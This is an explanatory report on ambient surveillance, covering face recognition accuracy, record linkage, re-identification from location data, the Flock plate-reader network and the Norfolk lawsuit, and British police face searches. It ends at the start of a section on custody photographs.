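# Ambient surveillance and data linkage: how face recognition, gait analysis and joined databases give incidental images consequences

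## What incidental collection is and how records are joined

Ambient surveillance is the recording of everyone who passes through a place, usually by fixed cameras, whether or not anybody is looking for them. Examples include closed-circuit television in streets, shops and stations, and number-plate readers (ALPR in the United States, ANPR in Britain), which photograph passing vehicles and turn each plate into searchable text. Record linkage is the joining of entries in different databases that concern the same person, vehicle or device. Statisticians were writing about it in the 1940s, in work unrelated to cameras. Somebody who combines the two can start with a picture of a passer-by and use other records to work out who it shows, where that person lives or where else they have been.

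Incidental collection means recording people who are not the target of any inquiry but happen to be in view of a device that records everyone. Almost everyone in ambient surveillance images is recorded this way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses "collateral intrusion" for much the same thing in its guidance on drones. Secondary use means using a record for a purpose other than the one it was made for. For example, a car park operator photographs number plates to charge for parking, and a detective later asks for the photographs to place a suspect in town or confirm an alibi.

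### From a street camera to a name

Suppose a camera above a crossing records a frame at 17:42 on a Tuesday, showing a woman on the kerb and a grey van behind her. Five things can happen to that frame.

1. Capture. The system stamps the frame with a place and a time. Plate readers, according to the ICO, generally keep a picture of the whole vehicle, a close crop of the plate and the plate as text, and commonly add the date, time and location.
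2. Extraction. Software pulls out something it can look up: the characters on the van's plate, or a numerical description of the woman's face, or of her build, clothes and walk.
3. Search. Software compares that identifier with stored ones. It can do so on the spot, against a watchlist, which is a list of faces or plates that triggers an alert (for plates, a hotlist). Or an officer can run the image months afterwards, which makes it a retrospective search.
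4. Joining. A hit often yields little more than a photograph with a record number, or a plate with a registered keeper. An investigator follows it into other records, such as addresses, payments and journeys.
5. Storage. The operator keeps the frame, the identifier and the log of hits for a retention period, the time before deletion.

Storage happens alongside the other steps, but it comes last here because people can repeat the middle three steps on a stored frame to answer a different question.

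A number plate is easier to use as an identifier than a face, because the state issues plates for people to read and look up, whereas software has to generate a number from a face. The ICO treats a plate as personal data once a surveillance system collects it to identify someone, because the operator will probably then find the driver or keeper.

### Embeddings, thresholds and kinds of search

Face recognition software represents an image as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. A neural network computes the embeddings so that those of the same person lie close together. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual search. Given a new picture x, the software finds the stored picture x′ that minimizes the distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, where g is the network, and returns the name attached to x′. There is always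 a nearest picture, even if the person in x has never been photographed before.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which benchmarks this software, describes the sequence: find and align the face, compute its embedding, compare it with another embedding to get a similarity score, and declare a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts.

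The image to be identified is the probe, and the stored set of known images is the gallery. Verification compares a probe with one claimed identity (1:1), as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the photograph in the passport. Identification searches the whole gallery (1:N), and Grother distinguishes two ways of running it. In "lights out" identification, the software reports only candidates that score above a threshold, and nobody checks them. In an investigation, the system's owner can set the threshold to zero, and a person reviews however many candidates the software ranks highest. In Grother's illustration, the top candidate scores 3.142 and the eighth scores 0.016, but the eighth face still appears on the reviewer's list.

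The success of a search depends heavily on whether the person is in the gallery. In a closed-set search the searcher knows that the person is there, while in an open-set search the person may not be. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses the closed-set measure, which takes each record in the gallery in turn as the probe and counts how often the search finds the right person. A searcher with a street image rarely knows that the person is in the gallery. On the accuracy of face recognition, Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed provided that the gallery holds a reasonably recent picture of the person, the image is of decent quality and nobody has manipulated it.

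*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Galleries often hold several pictures of one person. If the top candidate is the person in the probe, that candidate's other pictures should also rank high, whereas a lookalike's should be scattered further down. The paper describes a classifier trained on those ranks, which worked with four different face matchers and on probes that were blurred, low-resolution or showed someone in sunglasses. It needs extra pictures of the candidate, and many galleries have only one per person.

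### How many strangers match

The expected number of false matches from one search is the gallery size multiplied by the false match rate. At a rate of one in a million, a gallery of 150 million yields

150,000,000 × 0.000001 = 150

wrong candidates for a single probe. One in a million is a good rate. Grother notes that Apple gives roughly that figure for Face ID, where it means that a stranger who picks up a phone has one chance in a million of opening it. To bring the expected number of strangers below one in the large gallery, the rate would have to be better than one in 150 million.

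The 150 is a count, not a probability. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the gallery size. This is close to N × f only when that product is small. If f is one in a million, the chance is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 and 63% for a gallery of a million, and a false match is almost certain at 150 million. NIST warns that the formula fits only software that treats a search as N separate comparisons. A significant minority of algorithms work differently, and some of them keep the chance of a false match steady as the gallery grows.

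The false match rate f varies with the people being compared and the quality of the images. Grother shows results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. NIST accounts for this variation by multiplying each demographic group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery, then adding the results. Poor images also raise the rate. Grother shows that strangers start to get high scores when a face is shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels, and a distant street camera may capture little more detail than that.

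Larger galleries also make ranked lists without a threshold less accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in which Vareto and colleagues found that the share of searches ranking the right person first falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, from 1,000 people to 64,000. In another study it covers, Pangelinan and colleagues found that this happens because the best score among strangers gradually rises as the gallery grows, while the true person's score stays the same. The most likely wrong match from a very large gallery is therefore someone who closely resembles the person in the probe, and a human reviewer will also find that candidate convincing.

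Some techniques lose accuracy much faster than others as the gallery grows. Rocher and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to 476 sets of results, covering faces, writing style, phone apps, location traces and more. In their example, a technique correctly names 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000, and the curve predicts about 21% in a gallery of 10,000. Good face recognition loses accuracy far more slowly than that. Even so, a trial on a few hundred volunteers is a poor guide to how a system will perform on a city.

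### Exact and probabilistic joins

The simplest way to join two databases is on a shared key. If a camera log and a vehicle register both hold plate numbers, their records can be joined by matching those numbers. The key can also be a combination of ordinary facts. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) recounts how Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a released database. The database included each patient's gender, date of birth and postal code, which she matched to the governor's details in the public list of voters. Exact joins are fast, but one misread character on a plate can break the link or create a link to somebody else's car.

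When records share no reliable key, analysts combine weak clues. *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023) reports that Newcombe and colleagues published one of the first procedures for this in 1959, and that Fellegi and Sunter gave it a statistical basis ten years later. Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that the method is optimal in the sense that, for the error rates analysts will tolerate, it leaves the fewest pairs as possible links.

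The British Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, written for users of its free linkage software, Splink, lists three quantities used to calculate the probability that two records match. The first, λ, is the probability that any two records belong to the same person before they are compared. For each clue, m is the probability of seeing it if the records belong to the same person, and u is the probability of seeing it if they do not. Each clue multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. If two records of one person agree on postcode 90% of the time and records of two different people do so once in 10,000, agreement multiplies the odds by 9,000. Agreement on gender has a u of about one half, so it can only about double the odds, which is why Linacre, in an online introduction to the method, gives postcode more weight than gender. The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent,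 which they often are not in real records.

The final step in joining records also uses a threshold. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a system that compares names, dates of birth and addresses across prison, probation and court records. If the probability that two records match is above a set level, the system gives them a common identifier, and they are then treated as belonging to one person. The software's documentation advises a higher threshold where false matches do the most harm, and a lower one where missed matches do.

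An invented case shows how records can be joined. At 18:02 a number-plate reader logs a van entering a car park. The vehicle register lists its keeper as a plumbing firm with 40 drivers, so the plate identifies the company but not the driver. At 19:47 somebody types the same plate into the ticket machine and pays with a card in the name J MOORE, which thousands of people share. A camera above the machine records the payer's face, and a search of 200,000 photographs returns 20 candidates, who may or may not include the payer.

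These records can now be joined. The plate number links the camera log to the payment exactly, and the place and minute link the payment to the face. The firm's staff list has two J. Moores, John and Joseph, and Joseph Moore is among the 20 candidates.

To estimate how strong this evidence is, we can start with even odds between the two men and an 80% chance that the search lists Joseph's photograph if he was at the machine. If John was there instead, and wrong candidates were drawn at random, Joseph's photograph would have one chance in 10,000 of being among the 20 listed out of 200,000. The odds in favour of Joseph would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.0001, or 8,000 to one. But wrong candidates resemble the person in the probe, and Grother lists siblings among the causes of high scores between different people. If John and Joseph are brothers, a picture of John might well bring up Joseph half the time,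 which would reduce the odds to 1.6 to one. An investigator would see the same result on screen in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a colleague borrowed the card.

### How few sightings single out one person

Some records in the van case included names, but removing names from a database protects people less than one might think when what remains is a list of their movements. The best-known demonstration, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), used the mobile phone location records of 1.5 million people. The study drew a few random points, each a place and a time, from one person's trace and counted how many traces in the dataset contained all of them. If only one did, the points singled that person out. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two points singled out more than half. Using less precise places and times made only a small difference.

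Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro objected early on that the 2013 team had not identified anybody, and that four points about a stranger are hard to obtain. Narayanan and Felten replied that the team had not been trying to identify anybody, that many people post such points themselves, and that the two most useful points are likely to be the person's home and workplace, which neighbours know and data brokers sell.

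The statistician Khaled El Emam objected that the evidence came from too small a dataset. In a larger population, more people share the same few points, and he estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records from a million people. (De Montjoye was defending an earlier result.) With three points, the share singled out fell from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. With four points it was still 98%. El Emam's method, applied to the same data with two points, predicted 30%, but the true figure was about 70%. For a country of 60 million, the 2021 paper's model estimates 93% with four points, though the paper proves only that the share is at least 22%,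 or at least 87% with five points. The 1% figure therefore looks wrong, but the exact share for a whole country is still a model's estimate. The share also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports nearly 75% from four points among frequent callers in Shenzhen, levelling off near 80% with more points.

A harder problem for the 2013 result is that being unique in a dataset does not reveal a person's name. Someone has to match the trace with a second source, and sources disagree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Anonymization and De-Anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, tested such matching with a week of phone network traces for 2,161,500 people in Shanghai and the locations that 56,683 of them had sent to the social network Weibo. They knew which trace belonged to whom. Five points were enough in theory to single out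 over 75% of people, but nine published matching methods scored about 20% at best on the real pairs, using a measure that rewards ranking the right trace near the top. More than 37% of the Weibo locations were over two kilometres from the phone network's position for the same hour, and only 30% fell in the same time slot as the matching network record. New methods that tolerate such mismatches did about 17 percent better. All of these tests were closed-set, which makes matching easier because the right trace is always among the candidates.

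Camera records probably avoid some of that trouble, because plate readers are fixed in place and two reads within one network do not disagree about where a camera was. *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (Gao, Sun and Cai, 2019) applied the uniqueness test to a month of plate reads from 516 detector sites in Guangzhou. Five reads singled out about 90% of vehicles, even with the time of each read blurred to half a day. However, the test used 100,000 vehicles drawn at random from 14 million, and the paper found that the number of vehicles sharing a single read grows in proportion to the number in the dataset. Barth Jones (2020), a critic of much re-identification research, points out that a record can be unique in a sample without being unique in the population, and that even a record unique in the population may be impossible to link to a name. The Guangzhou figure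 establishes only uniqueness in a sample. This limitation hardly matters for police, who hold the plate numbers and can find a vehicle's keeper without statistics.

Hiding where and when a dataset was collected protects people even less. One publisher hid both for a set of movement traces from 100,000 people in Japan, but *Breaking Anonymity at Scale* (2025) recovered the place and time from patterns in population density and daily activity. American lawyers have a related idea, the mosaic theory, under which many observations that are each lawful alone can together amount to a search.

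### Why old archives gain power

All these figures hold for the software of their day, and better software can later be run on the same stored pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed the effect of this on Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter a photograph almost invisibly before its owner posts it, so that face recognition systems trained on the photograph will fail to recognise the owner later. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a recognition model published in March 2021 made it useless. LowKey failed against a model adapted from one that appeared in the same month as LowKey. A collector of photographs did not need to know that the programs existed and could simply keep the pictures until a newer model worked on them, because nobody can alter a picture that someone else has already copied.

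The same holds for a passer-by on old CCTV who took no precautions. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave a score so low that almost half of all pairs of strangers would have reached it. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. In another demonstration, Grother placed a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later snapshots. By 2026 the software ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when searching with a photograph in full profile. Some pictures still failed to match. Grother still lists very poor image quality as a problem, and better software cannot recover facial detail that the camera did not record.

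Galleries also grow. A probe that matched nobody in 2015 may match someone today because that person has since applied for a passport or been arrested. The archive's owner can benefit from new software only if they kept the images, since a new network generally cannot use the embeddings that an old one produced.

Deletion is the only measure that later software cannot undo, but it works only before copies spread. Narayanan and Felten give the example of New York, which released data on about 173 million taxi trips with the driver and cab numbers disguised. Once somebody had undone the disguise, the city could not recall the data. The ICO gives the example of a gym that uses a plate reader to enforce a two-hour limit in its car park and keeps the details of every car, including those that left on time. The ICO thinks the gym probably has no reason to keep the details of those cars for long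 and should delete them as soon as appropriate. The gym would lose nothing by deleting them, but a driver might later need the record to prove where the car was that evening.

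## Number-plate readers: Norfolk's cameras and the wider Flock network

A single plate reader at a gym records when a car arrives and when it leaves. The police in Norfolk, Virginia, a city of 66 square miles, have 176 readers, which photograph nearly every car that passes them. Two local drivers sued to stop this. The first court to rule decided against them, but the lawsuit made the city and its supplier disclose far more about their plate-reader network than police usually publish.

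Most of the facts below come from two documents. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), a judge ruled for the city in January. The *Opening Brief of Appellants* by Soyfer and Frommer (2026) sets out the drivers' appeal. The brief is one side's account, though it relies heavily on testimony from city and company witnesses.

### How the cameras record a car and find it again

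Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, rents the cameras to Norfolk for $2,500 a year each. They sit on poles beside the road and photograph traffic in one direction, day and night. On average they catch 97% of passing vehicles, and most of the ones they miss are hidden behind another car. Flock's software reads the plate and adds what the company calls a Vehicle Fingerprint: the make, type and colour of the car, plus features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. An officer can use the fingerprint to find a car even if the software misread its plate.

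A police captain used maps of violent crime and emergency calls to choose the camera sites. The department also looked for routes a suspect could take to avoid the cameras, and put cameras where traffic enters and leaves the city. Some junctions have four cameras, one for each direction, so the 176 cameras form 75 clusters.

The system counted 41,148,215 passing vehicles between 30 March and 27 April 2025, or about 1.4 million a day, with many cars counted repeatedly. At the rental price, each record costs the city less than a tenth of a cent.

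The system checks the plates of passing cars against hotlists, which include vehicles named in AMBER alerts for abducted children. Officers can also add their own lists. If a listed car passes, officers receive the time and place. They can also search stored records by full or partial plate, fingerprint features or both. Even without a suspect, they can retrieve every photograph that one camera took in a chosen period and so list the cars that passed it.

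The hunt for the man who shot ten people at Brown University in December 2025 shows how a search by features works. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup facing growing backlash against surveillance capitalism* (Gioino, 2026) reports that police in Providence, Rhode Island, had no name or plate number, only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found 14 records of the car since 1 December, all of them incidental images when the cameras made them. The photographs gave police the plate number, which led to a car rental. Less than a week after the shooting, they traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

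### What two drivers' records reveal

Lee Schmidt is a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk. Crystal Arrington is a healthcare worker who lives in neighbouring Portsmouth and often drives clients to appointments in Norfolk. Outside the lawsuit, the Norfolk police never searched for either of them. Their records from 19 February to early July 2025 look like this:

| | Schmidt | Arrington |
|---|---|---|
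| Photographs by Norfolk's police cameras | about 475 | about 325 |
| Photographs by all Flock cameras in the region | at least 526 | at least 849 |
| Full plate reads per day in Norfolk | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Average time between reads | 47.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Average distance between reads | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles |

The city says the counts are too high because one camera sometimes photographs the same car twice within seconds. The drivers say they are too low because the city's expert discarded about half of the raw data, in which the plate was missing or incomplete. Both drivers' cars are among the 5% of vehicles with the most full plate reads, so an average car has fewer than either of theirs.

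Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst working for the drivers, tried to read the records as a detective would. He inferred from repeated patterns when and how often Schmidt went to his local supermarket. He also inferred when Arrington visited her father, and how long she stayed, on a day when the cameras recorded her 14 times. Wheeler acknowledged that these inferences were not certain, and the city's expert, the labour economist Valentin Estevez, called them speculative. To make the second inference, an officer would also need to know where Arrington's father lives, which police can look up.

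Two people are a small sample, so Chad Higdon-Topaz, a mathematician also working for the drivers, simulated more than 15,000 trips across Norfolk using the region's transport planning data. About 79% of the trips passed at least one camera. In 55%, the cameras recorded the car often enough for someone to infer its route between the first read and the last. For a hypothetical person with six regular trips, the chance that the cameras would expose at least one was 99.4%, and the chance that they would expose at least three was 77.9%.

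Those last figures are less impressive than they sound, because the calculation seems to treat a person's trips as more or less unrelated. Six independent trips, each with a 55% chance of exposure, would give the same 99% and 74%. Most real trips start or end at the same house, so somebody who lives beside a cluster of cameras will have nearly every trip recorded, while somebody who lives far from any camera may have hardly any recorded. The 55% figure is more useful, but it still comes from a model, and the actual records had long gaps.

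The judge gave great weight to the gaps between camera sightings. The cameras record a car only as it passes one of 75 spots. They do not record where it parked or, in most places, where the trip began and ended. In a 45-minute gap, a driver could see a doctor or sit in traffic. The records also track the car, which a spouse or colleague may be driving. The judge accepted that police could roughly reconstruct a route, or link a car to a church near a camera, but held that this fell short of tracking all of a person's movements. The drivers have appealed.

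Gaps between plate reads can also be informative. Higdon-Topaz picked out intervals longer than the drive between two cameras should take, then mapped the places a driver could have reached in the spare time. Plate reads are much better at disproving a driver's story than at establishing where he went, because one read in the wrong place can contradict the story, while dozens may not reveal a destination. In a state court hearing, a Norfolk officer used plate reads to show that a suspect had not taken the route he claimed.

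### How sharing extends one city's cameras

Norfolk's police can search 43 other Flock cameras inside the city, including those of the public housing authority, Norfolk State University, and Home Depot and Lowe's stores. Drivers cannot judge how often they are recorded from the number of cameras in their own town, because cameras elsewhere in the region may record them too. Those cameras raised Schmidt's total by about a tenth but multiplied Arrington's by 2.6, because she lives and drives in other cities as well.

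Gioino reports that Flock's national network is far bigger, with cameras in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states. The company says they generate over 20 billion data points a month. Officers can search thousands of jurisdictions at once if those jurisdictions share their data, which Flock advertises as a reason to sign up. A city that shares its plate reads opens them to officers who answer to other departments and work under other rules, and the city sees only the reason the searcher typed.

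Norfolk shared its plate-reader data with hundreds of agencies, and according to one message in the court record, the city was "happy to allow sharing to anyone who would like it." Since July 2025, a Virginia statute has limited sharing to agencies within the state.

Sharing with immigration agencies has caused the most alarm. Michigan Public (2026) describes residents in several cities campaigning against the cameras because they feared local data was helping federal deportations. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection access Illinois plate data through its national lookup feature, according to a review of surveillance technology published by the City of Berkeley (2026). That month, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run pilot programmes with federal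 agencies and said it had paused them.

Other claims remain allegations. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, accusing it of illegally sharing Flock data, and Oakland faced a separate lawsuit the next month. Cutting off federal accounts would not prevent a federal agent from asking a local officer to run a search. The log would then show the officer's department and whatever reason the officer gave.

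### Products that join plate reads to other records

Flock also sells software that automates some detective work. Convoy Analysis identifies cars that repeatedly turn up in the same places at about the same times, which can reveal a suspect's associates. It could also pick out two parents who drop their children at the same school. Real-Time Routing uses past traffic to suggest which way a car will go after it passes a camera. A Vehicle Journey Map plots all the sightings of one vehicle. Convoy Analysis and Real-Time Routing cost extra. A Flock witness conceded that an officer who knows the area would probably predict a car's route better than the software. Officers can also do these analyses by hand from the plate records.

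The more important link in Norfolk is between plate reads and video. The police combine their feeds in a Real Time Crime Center, which has access to thousands of city-owned and private cameras as well as traffic cameras. They keep the footage for 3 to 30 days. The department also plans to have 65 video cameras of its own in roughly the same areas as the plate readers, and half are already running. A plate read tells police where and when to look, and a nearby video camera may show who was in the car.

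The judge and the drivers disagree most sharply about whether a court should consider what police can deduce by combining the reads with everything else they hold. The drivers say it should. The judge replied that the more police have to add from elsewhere, the less the plate readers themselves can be said to track anyone. The distinction may not matter much to a driver, since the police have both sets of records.

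### What the search logs show

Flock logs each search along with the reason the officer typed. Norfolk's cameras went up in 2023, but no police official there looked at the log until May 2025. By then officers had run more than 230,000 searches. The three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of the searches. One officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification", and another repeatedly entered "la la la la".

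Entries like these cite no case, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the search was proper. The 2025 Virginia statute was supposed to fix that. Norfolk's officers may now search only on reasonable suspicion of a crime, for a missing or endangered person, in a trafficking case or after a qualifying hotlist alert, and they must enter a case or call number. They still do not need a warrant or a supervisor's approval. A city witness testified that nobody checks whether the case numbers are real, because it would take too long.

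The department has found two instances of misuse, neither through an audit. This could mean misuse is rare in Norfolk, but the result would be roughly the same if nobody could spot misuse from the log.

Cases elsewhere suggest that some officers use the cameras to follow people they know. In August 2026, police in Florida arrested an officer accused of making more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026. Gioino discusses this arrest alongside the Brown University case. Soyfer and Frommer cite a newspaper report that a Kansas police chief used Flock cameras 164 times to track an ex-girlfriend. They also cite the arrest of a police chief in Braselton, Georgia, for harassment and stalking.

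Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) lists several cases of alleged misuse in central Ohio. Two Columbus officers came under suspicion in September, and two officers in nearby Reynoldsburg resigned over the allegations against them. The only officer penalized so far was a Franklin County deputy, who was suspended for a month in October after an audit.

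The Florida officer's alleged searches averaged about one a day for nearly two years. A program that counted how often each user looked up the same plate would have flagged them within weeks. Banks run such checks on customer accounts, but a Flock witness in the Norfolk case said that the company did not and left customers to audit their own records. It also did not monitor for odd access patterns, such as a Norfolk user logging in from Alaska. The audit in Franklin County suggests that reviewing the logs can uncover misuse.

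### Whether plate readers solve crimes

Langley replies to critics that "Flock helps solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved", and he points to missing children, murders and stolen cars. The court accepted that Norfolk's police had found stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that witnesses saw leaving the scenes of violent crimes with the system's help. The Brown University case strongly supports his claim, because investigators had almost no other leads and got the plate from the camera reads.

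Langley's word "otherwise" is much harder to support. In 2024 Flock claimed in a published study that police used its technology in solving about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, an academic who had helped to oversee the study, later told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about it. Even if the figure were right, it would include some cases that officers would have solved without Flock. Stolen cars, for example, are often found abandoned whether or not a camera has recorded them.

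Older, independent studies have reached more cautious conclusions. In 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a randomised experiment in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions, which found no drop in crime at hot spots that got patrols with plate readers compared with those that did not. A trial in Mesa, Arizona, published the following year by Taylor, Koper and Woods, found that officers with readers checked far more plates and found more stolen cars than officers checking by hand, but did not reduce car theft. In 2019, Koper and Lum reported some signs of improvement in clearance, the share of cases that police close, for car theft and robbery.

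The two experiments tested a few plate readers on patrol cars and mainly measured deterrence. A fixed network with weeks of stored history is probably most useful to detectives after a crime. The null results in Virginia are therefore weak evidence about how well Norfolk's network works, and so is a list of successes chosen by the company. The fairest reading of the evidence is that plate networks clearly help in some cases, including very serious ones, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Researchers may be able to get one from the wave of cancellations in 2026, by comparing clearance rates in cities that switched their cameras off with those in similar cities that kept them.

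### How long the reads last

Hardly any plate reads match a hotlist. In 2020 California's state auditor found that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images Los Angeles police had stored showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when photographed. Soyfer and Frommer say that in Norfolk, too, only a tiny fraction of detections set off an alert.

Reads that match no hotlist can still be useful later, though critics often cite such figures as proof that they are not. Police did not know the Nissan's plate when it drove past Providence's cameras, so those reads would have counted as non-matches. The figures do show that hotlist alerts cannot justify keeping the data, because an alert is triggered as the car passes. Only later searches can justify storage, and whether they do depends on how old the useful reads tend to be.

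The rules differ enormously. The table applies each one to Schmidt's rate of 3.2 full reads a day and shows how many reads an officer would find on any given date if Norfolk's cameras followed that rule.

| Rule or contract | Time kept | Schmidt's reads on file |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | almost always none |
| Virginia, since July 2025 | 21 days | about 67 |
| Flock's usual period | 30 days | about 96 |
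| British police | 12 months | about 1,170 |
| Georgia, limit set in 2018 | 30 months | about 2,900 |
| A Flock contract in Los Angeles | 5 years | about 5,800 |

New Hampshire's rule lets police receive alerts but not keep an archive of reads, and Breached.Company, a security news site, recommends it as a model for that reason. Providence's police could not have found the Nissan under such a rule. They could have found it under Virginia's, because even the reads from 1 December were less than three weeks old when the search for the driver ended. One case is not enough to set a retention period, but police forces could look up the age of the reads that helped them in all their cases, and a legislature could ask them to do so before it chose a limit.

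A long archive reveals habits as well as trips. A car recorded near the same church on all three Sundays in three weeks of reads might be there by chance, but a year of reads covers 52 Sundays, enough to show whether it is there regularly. Gioino reports that the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found that the five-year contract let Flock keep the data and use it for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". Flock's general position is that the data belongs to its customers.

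Norfolk does not apply its 21-day retention limit to reads that officers download for a permitted purpose, so an officer could build up a longer record of one car by downloading every three weeks. Sharing adds to the difficulty because the agencies in a network may keep reads for different periods, a problem that the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* also raises.

### Cities leaving Flock

The political reaction came quickly. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by Secure Justice, an Oakland campaign group, that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone. Only days earlier, Gioino had put the number of terminated contracts at 82. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose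 not to renew. The 214 are about 4% of Flock's more than 5,000 communities, so most customers have stayed.

Opposition to Flock crosses party lines. Two Arizona cities ended their contracts on the same day in August, and *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) notes that one leans left and the other right. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reports that the Indiana city's council voted 8–0 that week to stop using the readers. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* adds that the state governments of Texas and Florida both restricted the use of Flock within the same two weeks.

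Cities have cancelled for different reasons. Lee (2026) reports in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* that Mountain View, California, cancelled in February because of unauthorised access to its data, and that Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its system. Plymouth cancelled after the cameras wrongly flagged a journalist's car. Feder (2026) writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month later the company still would not say when it would remove the cameras, and that the police chief unplugged them. In Eugene, Oregon, police learned from a member of the public that Flock had reactivated a camera they had ordered it to turn off.

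Police misuse has since become a more prominent reason for cities to end their Flock contracts. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a local news report republished by a campaign group, says that several members changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. On 2 December the president of the Columbus council announced that the city would let its contract lapse on Christmas Day.

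Some cities that left Flock have kept using plate readers by hiring Axon, a rival supplier. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, turned down a replacement contract with Motorola in September, even though it would have used fewer cameras. In Columbus, Mayor Andrew Ginther still calls the technology very valuable, but he wants an independent audit, better safeguards and "the right partner" before the city considers it again.

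## British police face searches: CCTV stills, passport photographs and live cameras

A number plate identifies a car but not its driver. British police can also search by face. Every force can compare a face in a still from someone's video with about 19 million photographs of people who have been in custody. Some forces also use live street cameras that compare every passer-by with a watchlist. Searching old footage depends on someone having kept it, whereas police using live cameras are meant to delete almost all face measurements immediately.

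### From a bus camera to a suspect

In 2021 a court jailed Craig Walters for life for attacking a woman after following her off a bus. South Wales Police had used face recognition on CCTV images, including some from the bus, to arrest him within 48 hours. The bus camera also filmed the other passengers, and nobody would have had much reason to look at the footage without the attack. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites the case as an example of retrospective search.

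Officers first gather video from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media and find a frame showing the person they want to identify. According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, they send it to an operator trained in face searches, who submits it to the Police National Database (PND), a pool of records from police across the United Kingdom. The software finds the face, computes an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. If the software cannot find the eyes, the operator can mark them by hand and search again.

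The software ranks the candidates by similarity and lists those above the threshold, up to a set number. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match that looks right to the investigating officer, who checks it again. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system classes the result as intelligence, not evidence. Before acting on a match, officers must look for something else that links the person to the crime.

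Police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to Parliament's research office, POST. In the year to March 2026 they ran 291,341, and 74% of those returned at least one candidate. The later figures come from an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. In October 2023 the policing minister asked every chief constable to double the number of searches. Inspectors later wanted forces to run a search before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

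The main attraction of face search is speed. South Wales Police found that identifying somebody took around 14 days without it and typically minutes with it. That comparison covers successful identifications, so it doesn't show how often a search succeeds. The 74% figure doesn't show this either, because the software can return a list made up entirely of the wrong people. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* gives a far lower figure for Scotland. The two figures probably measure different things, since an officer may not accept a listed candidate as a match.

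Human review is the main safeguard, but the inspectors found in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces also failed to record some of their searches, which makes it hard to find out later why a particular person became a suspect.

### Custody, passport and licence photographs

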